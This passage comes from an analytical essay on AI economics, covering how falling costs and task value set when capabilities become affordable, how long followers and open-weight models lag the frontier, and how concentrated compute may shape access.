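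Revenue can't keep growing fivefold a year for long either. A second year at that rate would take it from $1 trillion to $5 trillion by the end of 2028, or $50,000 for every knowledge worker in the United States. If growth falls short and spending slows, new capabilities would probably arrive later, but better methods could keep making existing ones cheaper.

### What is a longer task worth?

Human pay is only a rough guide to a buyer's budget, because a long task can be worth more than the hours it replaces. Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour splits an eight-hour job into eight one-hour tasks for an agent, and spends 15 minutes per task briefing the agent and checking its work. That takes two hours of the engineer's time, which costs $200. If a better agent can do the whole job with half an hour of briefing and checking, the engineer's time costs $50, so the better agent is worth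 up to $150 more.

Speed can also raise the budget. A company may pay more for AI than a person would charge if it gets the result tomorrow instead of next month. For work that no person can do, there is no human price to compare with, so the budget is what the result is worth.

Failures pull the other way. Ord points out that failing at a task can be much worse than never having tried it. If a success is worth V and has probability p, checking costs v and a failure does damage worth d, the most a buyer should pay for one attempt is

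p × V − v − (1 − p) × d

If a model has a 50% chance of completing a $500 task, checking its work costs $50, and a failure does $100 of damage, an attempt is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $150. If prices fall tenfold each year, a capability that first costs $50,000 takes 2.5 years to reach that limit, compared with 2 years to reach $500.

The wait for a task to become affordable is not very sensitive to these estimates, because it depends on the logarithm of the budget. Doubling a task's value makes it affordable less than four months sooner if costs fall tenfold a year, and nearly eight months sooner if they fall threefold.

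Which of the two dates a forecaster should use also depends on the value of the work. AI companies have a lot to gain from faster research, and OpenAI's researchers already use agents that would cost more per day at list prices than a junior researcher earns. A forecast of AI speeding up AI research should therefore stay close to the date a capability first exists. A forecast for routine office work should use the later date, when the capability is cheap. The value of routine work may also fall if hundreds of millions of agents are available to do it.

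### Who gets the best results first?

If costs fall tenfold a year, a buyer with a hundredth of another's budget gets each new capability two years later. The lag stays at two years as long as both budgets and the rate of decline stay the same. It may matter more or less over time, depending on what the buyer needs.

Fogelson and colleagues compared a developer that spends exponentially more on training with one on a fixed budget, which still gains from better chips and methods. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to zero and "mighty" if it doesn't. They proved that a measure is meek if it has an upper limit and never falls as computation increases. A measure with no upper limit is generally meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which itself grows extremely slowly.

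The next table applies this to two invented developers, a frontier developer and a follower, that both start at 50% on a test. The frontier developer's log-odds of success rise by 2 a year, and the follower's rise by 1. The horizons come from the same curve as before, with a β of 0.5.

| Years | Frontier score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Follower's errors per frontier error | Frontier horizon relative to follower's |
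|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 15 | 2.3 | 4 times |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10 | 6.6 | 16 times |
| 4 | 99.97% | 98.2% | 1.8 | 54 | 256 times |

In Fogelson and colleagues' projection from METR's trend, the gap in scores opens and then closes, while the gap in horizons keeps widening. Chess shows both outcomes. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program no longer helps against human players, though it still helps against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues note that even a tiny lead can be decisive where the best performer takes the whole prize, as with some contracts.

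Their argument also applies to buyers who use equally well-trained models but have different budgets per task. Success rates have an upper limit, so the buyer with less money eventually catches up. Horizons have no upper limit in principle, but on METR's tasks they have so far leveled off as spending on a single model increased. Spending more on the same model therefore gives a buyer a limited lead, while using a better-trained model gives a more lasting one. Fogelson and colleagues left open what happens when the richer buyer uses the extra money to run more tasks.

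Cheap models have recently trailed the best ones by months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by four months between January and June 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even a short lag can mean a large gap in capability when the frontier moves fast. If the four-month lag applied to time horizons that double every 89 days, open-weight models could do tasks only about two fifths as long as those the frontier models can do.

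Many buyers would barely notice a slowdown in frontier progress. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which tested agents on tasks drawn from many benchmarks, found that frontier models had the largest advantage on tasks of medium difficulty and little on the easiest and hardest ones. The other models cost a third to a half as much per attempt, although they used more tokens. A small business with simple jobs therefore loses little by using the cheaper models.

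*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which developers recover training costs from the few customers who need the best models, and open models serve everyone else. The cost of training a frontier model would rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to between $18 billion and $38 billion in 2030, depending on how scarce memory is. The scenario assumes that developers keep increasing the computation in their largest training runs about 2.5-fold a year.

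Access could also narrow because a few companies hold most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Chip-industry analyst Dylan Patel argues in a podcast episode (Patel, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by 2028, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If he is right, other buyers will depend on what those two companies choose to sell.

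The same wait applies to dangerous uses. Some harms depend on a model crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a key step in making a weapon. Fogelson and colleagues warn that developers on small budgets may eventually cross such a threshold, even if only the largest companies can today. If an attack first costs $50,000 to carry out with AI and the cost falls tenfold a year, defenders have about two years to prepare before people with $500 can afford it.
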